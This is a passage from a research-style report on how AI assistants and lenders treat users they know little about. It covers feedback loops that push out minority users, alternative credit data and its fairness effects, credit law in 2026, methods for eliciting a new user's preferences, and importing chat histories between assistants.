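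Now suppose quality does respond, and each percentage point the minority loses in share lowers its retention by one point:

| Period | Minority users, constant quality | Share | Minority users, falling quality | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.0% | 100 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 90 | 9.1% | 90 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 66 | 6.9% | 62 | 6.4% |
| 10 | 55 | 5.8% | 46 | 4.9% |
| Long run | 50 | 5.3% | 39 | 4.1% |

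Most of the decline comes from the original difference in retention, and the feedback makes it moderately worse. A company could easily miss the decline because, if quality stays constant, overall retention rises from 89% to 89.5% as the badly served minority shrinks.

The minority never disappears in this example because ten new members arrive every period, regardless of what happened to earlier ones. If people instead join on the recommendation of friends in the same group, fewer arrive as the group shrinks. When each group's share of newcomers matches its share of current users, the minority eventually disappears.

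### How equal groups can drift apart

The loop can start even when two groups are the same size. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, one of two such groups wants a setting of −1 and the other wants 1. The model chooses a single setting for everyone, and each person's error is the squared distance from what they want. The setting with the lowest average error is 0, which gives both groups an error of 1. A user with error $x$ stays with probability $e^{-x}$, so 37% of each group stays.

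If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the best setting moves towards it. Its members then see fewer errors, so more of them stay, while more of the other group leaves. Under the formula, the larger group's lead near the even split is multiplied by about $3/e$, or 1.10, each round, so the compromise is unstable. If users reacted less strongly to errors, or if the model moved less in response to small changes in its data, the groups could return to balance.

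In a simulation with two groups of 1,000 users, a model began with similar, high accuracy for both, but random variation soon favored one group. After 500 rounds, the other group supplied almost none of the data, and the model's accuracy for it had collapsed. This model, too, used one rule for everyone. A personalized assistant can in principle give each group the setting it wants, which would remove the conflict between groups that drives this feedback loop. The risk returns if the assistant personalizes poorly for rare preferences, as several of the reward models did.

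### What would break the loop

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy, distributionally robust optimization, changes what training minimizes. It prepares the model for the worst mix of users that is reasonably close to the actual one. In practice, it ignores every example whose error is below a threshold $\eta$ and minimizes the average of the squared excess above it. With a threshold of 1, an error of 2 counts as 1 and an error of 4 counts as 9, so training gives the most weight to the people the model serves worst. Unlike PAFO and similar methods, it does not require the company to know who belongs to which group. In the simulation, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

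The team also tested the method with people using software that suggests the next word as they type. They trained the software on tweets in African-American English and standard American English, in different proportions. Workers recruited online then reproduced tweets from one of the two sets, rated the software and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the 1,000 responses to simulate how the groups would change over time. For the African-American English tweets, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, with slightly worse results for the other set.

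By the formula above, that rise in retention would halve the share of the group who leave each period, which would double the group's long-run size if the same number of people kept joining. But people left only in the simulation. The workers said whether they would stop using the software, and they might have acted differently. They also did not necessarily speak the dialect they were typing.

The method also has trouble distinguishing unusual users from noisy ones. If someone makes contradictory choices, the model's errors for that person stay large no matter how well it learns, and the method gives those errors extra weight. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that malicious users could exploit this by posing as a badly served group. Ordinary inconsistency could be a problem for assistants too, since the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often contradicted their earlier choices.

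Developers can also weaken the loop by choosing training data for its coverage instead of taking whatever users supply. A group's departure then need not make the next model worse for that group. Improvements can also carry over between groups, as they may have done between software workers and others who use Claude to code. When an employer provides the assistant, people it serves badly may be unable to stop using it. This keeps their data in the system but does not by itself improve the answers they get.

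### Whether this has happened in assistants

Nobody appears to have observed the full loop in an AI assistant, but there is some evidence for its first step. In Anthropic's coding study, when novices' sessions ran into trouble, 19% ended in failure without any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The study does not follow people afterwards, so we don't know whether the novices who gave up on a session also stopped using Claude.

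The country data could fit the loop, since countries with little Claude use fell slightly further behind, but income, price and the kinds of jobs people do could produce the same pattern. Other evidence counts against the loop. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the range of tasks in the Claude app widened and the share of personal conversations rose from 35% to 42%. School holidays explain part of this, but Anthropic also reports an influx of casual users. At least in that period, casual users were arriving faster than any poor service was driving them away.

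The least certain step is whether a smaller user group leads to a worse model for that group. Unlike a recommender system, a language model learns much of what it knows from text that its users did not write. ChatGPT has settings that control whether a person's chats help improve its models, so use does feed into training, but how much this affects quality for a particular group is unknown. To find out, a company would need to record who stops using the assistant, how well it had served them, and whether later models serve similar people worse.

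## Alternative data in lending: who gains when more is known

A company with no record of someone can look for information elsewhere. Lenders can use alternative data, which is information outside traditional credit records, such as bank transactions or rent payments. This could break the cycle in which lenders refuse people with little credit history, which keeps them from building one. But the extra information can also reveal risks that lead lenders to refuse people they would otherwise have approved.

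### What a lender can learn about someone with no loans

Bank records, also called cash-flow data, show a person's income, spending and savings, and how often the account runs empty. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, turned raw transactions into 1,976 measures, including the number of days since the last overdraft. Someone who has never borrowed can use these records to show that they have a steady income and keep some of it in reserve, but the roughly 6% of US adults without a bank account have no such records to use.

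Rent is a large payment due on a fixed date, so for a person with no loans, rent history is the closest thing to a record of repaying a mortgage. Utility and phone bills are smaller, but more people pay them. Traditional credit files often show only unpaid bills, because most landlords and utilities do not report on-time payments. People who live with relatives, or whose names are not on the lease, gain little from either kind of record.

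Buy-now-pay-later companies let shoppers split a purchase into a few payments, usually over several weeks. These plans are loans, so they show directly whether someone repays, but many of the companies have not reported them to credit bureaus. Paying for a pair of shoes on time is also weak evidence that someone will repay a five-year car loan.

Digital traces include the type of computer someone uses and how they arrived at a website. Some lenders also use shopping habits, education or job history. These data exist for many people with no financial records, but their connection to repayment is much less obvious.

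### Applicants with no credit history

The largest measured gains are for people with no credit history. *Who Benefits from Alternative Data for Credit Scoring?* (Lee, Yang and Anderson, 2026) linked loyalty-card purchases at a Peruvian retailer with the country's credit registry and simulated a card company's decisions. Shopping data raised the approval rate for these applicants from 16% to between 31% and 48%. For applicants with an established history, it stayed at about 88%.

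Shrinkage explains this difference, since new information moves a lender's estimate most when there is little else to go on.

Yang and Lee, in *No credit history?*, describe habits that predicted repayment, including buying items on sale, shopping at regular times and paying by means other than cash. They report only a modest increase in defaults. The team also used the registry to see whether rejected applicants later borrowed elsewhere and repaid, which most studies of lending cannot do. But applicants who found another lender may have been safer borrowers than those who did not, and no bank has yet tested the method on real applicants.

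Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, found that even simpler data, a few digital traces, predicted default as well as a credit bureau score. They studied more than 250,000 observations from a German online retailer. The traces worked about equally well for customers with no score, and adding them to the score improved predictions for customers who had one. The credit was for retail purchases, so the result may not hold for larger loans.

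Data that predict repayment do not always lead to loans. In *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, Chioda, Gertler and colleagues found that records from a delivery app predicted repayment among Mexicans without a credit history, but that online lenders still lend mainly to people who have one. According to *Cracking the Credit Code* (2026), women, informal workers and owners of very small businesses remain underrepresented among borrowers despite the new scoring models.

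### Good borrowers with low scores

Some people's credit scores make them look riskier than they are. Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022), in *Invisible Primes*, looked for such people in the records of Upstart, a US online lending platform that considers education and employment as well as credit files. They compared Upstart's decisions with those of a traditional model that Upstart had developed with the CFPB, a US regulator. The traditional model would have refused 70% of the people with scores below 640 who got a loan. The paper's later journal version reports that Upstart approves 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject, and at lower interest rates.

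About two thirds of the improvement in accuracy came from the extra data and one third from a more sophisticated model. This fits Blattner and Nelson's view that thin files lack information and a better formula can't supply it.

The loans seem to have helped the people who got them. Upstart automatically refuses anyone whose debts exceed a set share of income, or who went bankrupt in the previous three years. Di Maggio and colleagues compared applicants just inside and just outside these limits, who should otherwise be similar, and found that those who could borrow were in better financial health afterwards. Upstart supplied the data and employed one of the three researchers, although its agreement with the researchers protected the study's independence.

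The same model would reject some people whom a traditional lender accepts. These people tend to be older, with longer credit histories, and are less likely to have attended college. For example, the model may reject an electrician who has repaid loans for thirty years but accept a graduate with only two years of repayments.

### Bank data and lower-income borrowers

Zhao and Cochran found a similar pattern with bank data, in a study for the nonprofit FinRegLab that JPMorgan Chase and Capital One supported. They analyzed 424,546 people who had opened a credit account in 2018 or early 2019. Their models used information from before the account opened to predict whether the person would default within a year. They then simulated a cautious lender that approves anyone with a predicted risk of 3% or less. Adding bank data to a credit score, with a standard statistical model, changed approval rates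 as follows:

| Borrowers | Score only | Score and bank data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Income up to $51,000 | 41.4% | 38.2% |
| Income above $51,000 | 69.7% | 71.5% |
| Recent serious credit problems | 9.6% | 11.1% |
| Black or Hispanic | 56.8% | 57.5% |
| White | 68.9% | 70.0% |

Bank data helped people with recent credit problems, perhaps because it showed that some had recovered. The rate for lower-income borrowers fell by 3.2 points, although the overall rate rose by one point.

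On balance, almost all the lower-income applicants who lost out would have kept up with payments for the year, so the lender spared only a few of them loans they could not repay. The share of lower-income defaulters whom the lender approved fell from 6.2% to 5.2%. But only about 5% of this group defaulted, so the change removed roughly 0.05 approved defaulters per 100 applicants, while total approvals fell by more than three per 100. This estimate is rough because the simulation weighted borrowers to match the national market. Most of those refused would have repaid because a lender with a 3% limit on default risk refuses people with a 4% risk, 96% of whom do not default.

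Some of the loss may come from incomplete records. Zhao and Cochran measured income as the money flowing into a person's linked accounts, and some people had not linked all of theirs. Someone whose salary went into an unlinked account would appear poor in both the model's data and the table.

A better formula had the opposite effect on lower-income borrowers. When the researchers applied machine learning to ordinary credit files without bank data, approvals of these borrowers rose from 40.3% to 43.0%. Adding bank data to that model reduced them to 42.0%.

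The study does not establish how bank data would affect people with thin files, because nearly everyone in it had a substantial credit history. It excluded the 2,588 people without a credit score, and only about 3,000 people had two or fewer accounts, too few for reliable results. For people with a score, adding bank data raised the AUC only from 0.866 to 0.870. Bank data alone had an AUC of 0.782, or 0.799 with machine learning. That is worse than a credit score, but it could still be valuable for someone who has none.

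Zhao and Cochran estimate that lenders could use bank data to assess 18 to 40 million US adults who have no credit score. They based this estimate on the CFPB's original figures for 2010, which imply 50 million such adults today. With the corrected figures for 2020, the same method gives roughly 16 to 26 million.

### How total approvals can rise while one group's fall

Better information spreads out a lender's estimates of default risk. If 100 people have an average risk of 8%, perfectly accurate estimates for each person would still average 8%, so if some are below the average, others must be above it. Who gains depends on how risky the lender previously thought each person was and on how much the new data reveal about them.

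Suppose a lender approves anyone with an estimated risk of 10% or less. Half of its 200 applicants have steady salaries and half have irregular incomes. A good credit score means a risk of 8% in either group, and a weak one means 12%. The lender then adds bank data:

| Applicants | Risk by score alone | Risk with bank data | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried, good score (60) | 8% | 50 at 4%, 10 at 28% | 60 | 50 |
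| Salaried, weak score (40) | 12% | 30 at 6%, 10 at 30% | 0 | 30 |
| Irregular income, good score (50) | 8% | 40 at 5%, 10 at 20% | 50 | 40 |
| Irregular income, weak score (50) | 12% | 25 at 11%, 25 at 13% | 0 | 0 |
| All (200) | | | 110 | 120 |

Total approvals rise from 110 to 120, and expected defaults among approved borrowers fall from 8.8 to 5.8. Approvals rise from 60 to 80 for salaried applicants but fall from 50 to 40 for applicants with irregular incomes. Eight of the ten people the lender newly refuses would have repaid. With bank data, the lender can identify many safe borrowers among salaried people with weak scores, but none among irregular earners with weak scores, whose accounts all look similarly unsteady.

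Yang and Lee suggest that a lender use shopping data only to reconsider applicants it would otherwise refuse. In the example, using bank data this way would keep all 110 original approvals and add the 30 salaried applicants, for a total of 140. The default rate among approved borrowers would fall slightly, from 8% to 7.6%.

The approval gap between the two groups would be 40 under both policies, with 80 against 40 under full use and 90 against 50 under a second look. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that ten irregular earners keep their loans only under a second look. But the lender has a reason to prefer full use, which avoids 4.8 expected defaults by dropping the 20 riskiest people with good scores.

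Better prediction can widen differences in interest rates even when nobody loses a loan. Andreas Fuster and colleagues tested this on US mortgages in *Predictably Unequal?* (2022) by replacing a standard model with machine learning, without adding new kinds of data. According to Zhao and Cochran's summary, approval rates rose modestly for every group, and most for Black borrowers. But Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than White borrowers to get a much lower risk estimate. When interest rates were based on the estimates, the gap between groups grew.

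By contrast, Zhao and Cochran also describe a machine-learning model by Albanesi and Vamossy that rated young, low-income and, in most cases, minority borrowers more favorably than a commercial score did. That model used detailed credit files, whereas Fuster and colleagues used standard mortgage information such as income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. The choice of inputs may therefore matter more than the use of machine learning.

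### Data that stand in for sex, race or class

A lender that never asks about sex or race can still infer them from other data. In Blumberg's *How Shopping Data Could Upend Credit Score System*, Lee suggests that people who often buy healthy food are probably more creditworthy. Such food can be expensive or hard to find in poor neighborhoods, so a score that rewards buying it could partly reward wealth.

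*Properties of Alternative Data for Fairer Credit Risk Predictions* (Lee and Yang, 2024) examines how the choice of data affects the gap in prediction accuracy between women and men. Lee and Yang used repayment records and supermarket purchases for 30,005 credit-card holders, whose sex was recorded by a membership scheme. With ordinary data, predictions were about 2.3% less accurate for women. They then added purchases from one product category at a time, testing 410 categories. Depending on the category, the gap changed by anywhere from +70% to −142%, and at −142% predictions were more accurate for women than for men.

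They give two reasons why the effect varies. First, the same purchase may be more informative about one sex than the other. If nearly all men in a sample buy cigarettes, for example, buying them reveals little about a man's risk but may reveal something about a woman's. Second, a purchase may indicate a person's sex, which lets the model learn a separate pattern for women without data on sex. A proxy can therefore improve predictions for a group whose risk the model previously predicted poorly, although the law may forbid using it.

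The extremes probably overstate what a lender could achieve. Only 14% of the cardholders were women, and the best and worst of 410 results will look more extreme than they really are if some of the variation is due to chance. The study also included only people who had already qualified for a card. But it supports a practical answer to the objection about proxies, which is to test each kind of data separately and leave out those that widen the gap. Lenders in many countries may not collect applicants' sex or race, so they would have to estimate them or let an outside auditor run the test.

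### Late bills, surveillance and consent

More visibility can be a disadvantage in itself. In *Credit Scoring and the Risk of Inclusion*, the sociologist Nopper (2020) told a US congressional committee that people who become visible to an unfair system may face a "visibility penalty". Her example is a utility company that tolerates late payment. A household short of money can pay for food first and settle the electricity bill two weeks later without being cut off. If the company reports the delay, this sensible decision counts against the household.

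Positive-only reporting, in which landlords and utilities report only on-time payments, would remove the explicit record of late payments. It works less well if lenders can count the gaps, since nine on-time rent payments in a year suggest that three were late or missed. An empty record is weak evidence of missed payments while most landlords report nothing, but it becomes stronger as more of them start reporting.

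Nopper also objects to the surveillance. Poor and Black Americans have long had less privacy than others, and she argues that "inclusion" may require them to expose more of their lives to companies that profit from the data. She doubts that more data would make those companies fairer or more open, and suggests considering whether society needs credit scores at all. She doesn't measure these risks in her statement, and the refusals in the Peruvian simulation show that people can also be harmed when lenders know too little about them. Her argument is strongest when the data go beyond what a loan requires. For example, a bank statement can show a payment to a clinic or a donation to a mosque, but a lender doesn't need to know about either to see that someone's income is steady.

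Asking for consent helps only if people can decline without being punished. In the example above, 110 applicants have good scores, and bank data would show that 90 of them have a risk of 4% or 5%. Suppose sharing becomes optional and those 90 share. The 20 who don't have an average risk of 24%, so the lender learns to reject anyone who keeps their records private. If ten of the safe applicants also decline because they value privacy, the average risk among those who decline is still over 17%, and the lender rejects those ten too.

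A second look avoids this, provided the lender judges people who decline by their credit score alone, as it would if bank data didn't exist. This protects people with a good score, but someone with no credit history who declines is still likely to be refused. For that person, an opt-in is better than having no way to qualify, but it leaves them little choice about sharing their bank data.

### Credit law in late 2026

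US law now offers less protection against unintended disparities. The CFPB's Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. The regulation used to cover disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group without a sufficient business reason. A rule in force since July 21 removed this form of liability, which the agency had already stopped using in enforcement (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission also decided not to enforce disparate impact (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

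Suppose most of the irregular earners in the example were women. Under the old regulation, the lender might have had to show that its use of bank data met a legitimate business need that no less harmful method could meet. Under the new one, it would generally be liable only if it intentionally treated women differently, including by deliberately using a proxy for sex. Home loans are different because disparate-impact liability still exists under the Fair Housing Act and in many states, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes.

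The change may not last, since courts may not accept the agency's reading of the law, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule. Rouzer (2026) describes their case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. They also challenge new limits on lending programs for disadvantaged groups. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the suit as the second challenge.

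Lenders must still tell applicants the main reasons for a refusal. Applicants can act on a reason like "frequent overdrafts", but not on the type of computer they used.

The rules on consumers' own data are also unsettled. Section 1033 of the Dodd–Frank Act, passed in 2010, gives people a right to obtain their financial records, subject to CFPB rules. In October 2024 the agency issued rules that would have let people send their bank data to a lender of their choice. It began reconsidering those rules in 2025, and that October a federal court barred it from enforcing them while it does so. Banks can share the data without these rules, but people then depend more on the terms that banks and data companies agree on.

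Another proposal, from the CFPB, would have strengthened consent. *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update* (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026) describes the plan, which covered data brokers. Where a company relied on a person's written permission to release a credit report, the plan would have required express consent for a named product or use and limited how long that consent lasted. The agency withdrew the plan in May 2025. Two months later, a court struck down a rule that would have kept most medical debt out of credit reports.

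The European Union regulates the scoring system itself. Its AI Act classifies AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless it is used to detect fraud. Developers must examine their training data for bias, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. Lenders must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and people it affects can ask for an explanation. These duties require lenders to look for disparities but don't limit their size. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

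### Reading a newcomer's mail or calendar

An assistant that connects to a newcomer's mail or calendar can fill an empty record on the first day, and the lending studies suggest that such data help most when a company knows nothing else. The benefit may be uneven, because a mailbox reveals more about an office worker who arranges meetings by email than about a cleaner who arranges shifts by phone. The second look is easier to apply here than in lending, because the assistant can consult the mailbox only when a generic answer would not be good enough, and people who connect nothing can keep the generic answers they would have got anyway. An unflattering fact such as a debt might lead a lender to refuse a loan, but it can make the assistant's advice safer. This advantage disappears if the company lets lenders or insurers use what the assistant reads. VoxEU's *Digital footprints and credit scoring*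 warns that companies can trace more of people's personal communication as more of their devices go online. Connecting a mailbox raises this concern more than sharing a bank statement does, because a mailbox contains many messages from people who never agreed to share them.

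## Remedies: asking new users, borrowing from other users and importing a history

An assistant with no record of a new user can ask them what they want, which leaves them in control of what they reveal. But few people will answer a long questionnaire before getting help with a sore back, so the assistant must choose its questions well.

### Choosing questions that reveal the most

Bose and colleagues propose CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation), a method that uses correlations between users' preferences. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. CAPE learns these correlations in advance from other people's complete profiles, which list everything each person wanted from an answer, and needs no further training when a new user arrives.

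Suppose past users who asked about back pain were of two types, 30% technical and 70% practical. They wanted the following things:

| Preference | Technical users | Practical users |
|---|---|---|
| Medical terms | 90% | 20% |
| References to studies | 80% | 10% |
| Humor | 50% | 40% |

Before asking any questions, the system assigns a newcomer a 30% chance of being technical. It then calculates how many bits of uncertainty about the user's type each question would remove. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and a 30–70 split has 0.88 bits.

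If the system asks about medical terms, there is a 41% chance of a yes, which would leave 0.93 bits, and a 59% chance of a no, which would leave 0.29. On average, 0.55 bits would remain, so the expected gain is 0.33 bits. The same calculation for humor gives a gain of only 0.006 bits, because the two types give similar answers. The system therefore asks about medical terms, and the newcomer says yes. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

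$$P(\text{technical} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = 0.66$$

The answer also raises the predicted chance that this person wants references to studies, which the system never asked about, from 31% to 56%. CAPE repeats these steps until it has used up its questions, then gives the predicted profile to a language model, which writes the response.

In their main tests, Bose and colleagues replaced the user types with a linear regression that predicts each preference from the answers so far. They compared it with a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask good questions. Both asked simulated users five questions. The scores run from 0, for an answer written without any information about preferences, to 100, for one written with the user's full profile:

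| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social situations | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask useful questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| No questions, average preferences assumed | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

In the paper's headline comparison, CAPE scored 80.8% and reinforcement learning scored 68.5%. A system that asked nothing and assumed every new user had average preferences scored 75.5%, so CAPE's five questions added only about five points. Reinforcement learning did worse than this baseline in three of the four subjects. It tended to settle on a fixed list of questions. In one medical example, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything they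 cared about.

Most of CAPE's advantage comes from the correlations. It closed 21% of the remaining gap with randomly chosen questions and 24% with carefully chosen ones. Choosing carefully saves the user about one question.

The same correlations can make the system's estimates less accurate for an atypical user. For a newcomer who likes medical terms but has no interest in studies, the estimate in the example would move in the wrong direction, from 31% to 56%. Rare types also take longer to recognize. If only 1% of past users were technical, the system would need four answers as informative as the first before its estimate for that type passed 50%. If no past user belonged to a newcomer's type, that type's starting probability would be zero, and Bayes' rule would keep it there whatever the person said.

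Bose and colleagues' test gives little evidence of how often this happens, because they dropped preferences that fewer than three users held, and borrowed correlations are most likely to fail the users with those preferences. They also dropped the most common preferences, so the test was not easy. The simulated users also answered more consistently than real people do.

### When asking makes answers worse

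An assistant without a method like CAPE can do harm by asking questions. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on ten sets of questions, with simulated users. Each model answered first without knowing the user's preferences, then after a chance to ask the user up to five questions, and finally with all the relevant preferences supplied.

In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and question set (29%), answers fitted users worse after the model asked them questions than before. Both this paper and the one on CAPE describe this as 29% of attempts, but each combination is an average over many conversations, so the share of individual conversations in which answers got worse could be higher or lower.

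The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to fit their answers to the user better. One or two replies may be enough to make a model change parts of an answer that already suited the user. But when Li and colleagues forced models to ask a fixed number of questions, longer questioning still made answers worse in mathematics and science, though it improved them in social reasoning.

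Tailoring also made the models less accurate. They got 65.2% of the questions right without personalization, 61.8% when they had the user's preferences from the start, and 60.1% when they had to ask. Two thirds of the loss therefore came from following the preferences, and the rest from having to ask for them. Li and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics teaches models a few reliable ways to solve a problem, and that the models make mistakes when a preference rules these out, for example when a beginner needs a solution without calculus.

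These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may ask better questions. Results varied widely among the 21 models. Five, including Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini, improved on all ten sets, but the best of those five achieved on average only 23% of the improvement that knowing the preferences would have brought.

### Choosing between finished answers

People who can't describe what they want may still recognize it. UserAlign, a method presented in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025), relies on this. A model writes 20 answers to a request, and the user repeatedly picks the better of two. Each choice rules out the preferences that would have favored the other answer. UserAlign then pairs the leading answer with the one that could still turn out to be better by the widest margin. It can stop when no remaining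 answer could beat the leading one by more than a set amount.

Pădurean and colleagues recruited 960 people to test this on food suggestions and on images, for which the pool held 40 candidates. Some participants played an assigned character, and the rest followed their own tastes. The table shows how often those following their own tastes preferred the final result to the model's default one:

| Task | Comparisons | UserAlign | Randomly chosen pairs |
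|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| Food | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Images | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| Images | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% |

A random suggestion from the food pool beat the default 43.8% of the time. The first five comparisons added about 35 percentage points to the win rate, and the next five added about 7. For images, going from 10 comparisons to 20 added less than three points, which could be due to chance with 120 people per setting. UserAlign's advantage over random pairs was also small for images.

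Sessions averaged about seven and a half minutes, which is long for a request as small as a dinner suggestion. UserAlign also starts from scratch with every request, so the effort does not build a history for later requests. Participants may have favored the final result partly because they had already chosen it in an earlier round.

UserAlign needs few choices because it treats each one as certain, so a single careless choice can rule out what the person wants. People often contradict choices they made days earlier, although they are probably more consistent within a few minutes.

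The method has an advantage for atypical users because it does not assume they resemble anyone else, but it can still fail them if none of the 20 answers suits them. To make this less likely, Pădurean and colleagues produced half of each pool by having the model generate different interests and write one answer for each.

### Guesses from past users and from a language model

A system that starts from other people's preferences needs data about those people. A new product has none, and an assistant may have little for a language with few users. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) tested whether a language model's general knowledge can replace this missing data. For a survey of Swiss travelers, for instance, they asked the model how many francs a person would pay to save an hour. They converted its answers into a prior over the person's preferences, then updated it as the person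 made choices.

They used seven surveys and tested the method on 100 people from each. Before the system had seen any of a person's choices, it predicted these percentages correctly:

| Survey | No prior knowledge | Language model, task only | Language model, task and user | Past users and user's details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| Trips in London | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
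| Cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric or gasoline car | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

The language model was much better than nothing, but data from past users did best in every survey. Arcanjo and colleagues calculated that a company would have to survey about six to 40 people to match the language model's prior on a measure that penalizes misplaced confidence. On plain accuracy, it would have to survey at most about six people in every survey except the one on beer, where it would need about 65. A language model's guess is therefore most useful for the first few dozen users of something new. An assistant with millions of users should already have better evidence for common tasks.

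Details about the person helped the language model in three surveys and hurt it in four. They raised accuracy by 15 points for London trips, where they included whether the person had a driving license and a car in the household, which limit how someone can travel. In the car and credit-card surveys, details such as age, sex and income lowered accuracy by one to four points. The prior built from past users lost at most 0.4 points when it included the same details. A method fitted to real choices can learn that a detail predicts little, while a language model may give it too much weight, which is stereotyping. With 100 people per survey, though, some of these small losses could be due to chance.

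American and Chinese buyers answered the same questions in the two general car surveys. When the language model was given details about each person, its prior assigned more probability than an uninformed prior to American buyers' actual choices, but less to Chinese buyers' choices. Chinese buyers' choices were harder to predict in general, but data from past Chinese buyers still helped. A Chinese company built the language model, Qwen3-32B, so a model does not necessarily describe people from its own country well.

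### How fast a user's own choices should take over

In the shrinkage formula, a user's own record gets a weight of $nT/(nT+S)$ after $n$ interactions, where $T$ was the variance of preferences between users. When the starting guess comes from a language model, $T$ should instead measure how far that guess is likely to be from the user's actual preferences.

Language models are bad at estimating this. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked for a plausible range around each guess, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the system learned at a reasonable speed. A range that is 16 times too narrow makes $T$ 256 times too small. If $S = 4$ and the correct $T$ is 1, a user's record should reach half the weight after four interactions. With a $T$ of 1/256, it would take 1,024 interactions, so an atypical user would be stuck with the model's initial guess for years.

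The developer should therefore set the spread from data, or at least make it wide. Arcanjo and colleagues chose one spread using data from a separate group of Swiss travelers and kept it for every survey. With this wide prior, a single observed choice erased the language model's accuracy lead over starting with no prior knowledge in the surveys on London trips, electric cars and beer. In three other surveys, a lead of two to four points remained at the end.

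Data from past users also favor the majority if most of those users had similar tastes. The weights that LINEUP shares across users gave good results from one record, but a system can borrow only patterns that its training preserved. Borrowing may therefore help users with minority preferences only if a method such as PAFO protects those preferences during training.

### Moving a history from one assistant to another

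A person who is new to one assistant may have years of conversations with another. In December 2025, Bendinelli wrote in *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?* that most chatbots let people export their data but none let them import any. Google then introduced an import tool for Gemini in March 2026, according to MacRumors' *Google Launches Gemini Import Tool for Switching From ChatGPT* (2026).

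Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes two ways to use Gemini's import tool. Users can paste a prompt from Gemini into their old assistant, which summarizes what it has stored about them, and then paste the summary into Gemini. They can also upload their full chat history as a ZIP file of up to 5 GB. The full history can include details that a summary omits. In an example from Google's *Make the switch*, Gemini uses an old chat about hotels in Barcelona to plan a trip around the neighborhood the user chose.

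Claude turns a pasted summary into separate memory entries that the user can check. The feature is available on free and paid plans, but Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls it experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. An import can therefore drop the facts that make someone's needs unusual. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) notes that by October 2026 Meta also accepted chat files from other services.

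An imported history can carry over old mistakes. If the previous assistant saved a user's false belief but not its own correction of it, as memory programs did in Bensal and colleagues' tests, the new assistant would start with that belief. Importing can also reduce users' privacy. Google, for example, uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) warns that companies may use people's data to trap them in a service, and that careless transfers could create privacy and security problems.

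Article 20 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain, in a machine-readable format, the personal data they have provided to a company and pass it to another company. Alston & Bird, a law firm, explains that regulators count data that a service observes, such as search history, as "provided", but not data that it infers. A user could therefore demand their chats but perhaps not the profile that an assistant has derived from them. The copied prompt lets the user obtain that profile anyway, provided that the old assistant answers it fully.

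The Digital Markets Act goes further for companies designated as gatekeepers. Its Article 6(9) requires them to provide free tools and continuous, real-time access to data that users have provided or generated, as the European Commission explains. Someone could then try a new assistant while it kept receiving their data from the old one. But when Bendinelli wrote, the Commission had not designated any AI assistant under this law.

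Google's import tools were also unavailable at first in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to its original instructions. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reports that Google later released memory and the switching tools there.

Importing a history helps experienced users who switch assistants. Google's instructions require access to another AI platform with saved chats, which a person who has never used an assistant does not have. Importing may even widen a gap among newcomers, since only those who arrive with a history can get tailored answers on the first day. People with no history can still type facts about themselves into Claude's memory, but they have to know which facts would matter.

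### When a general answer is better than a personal guess

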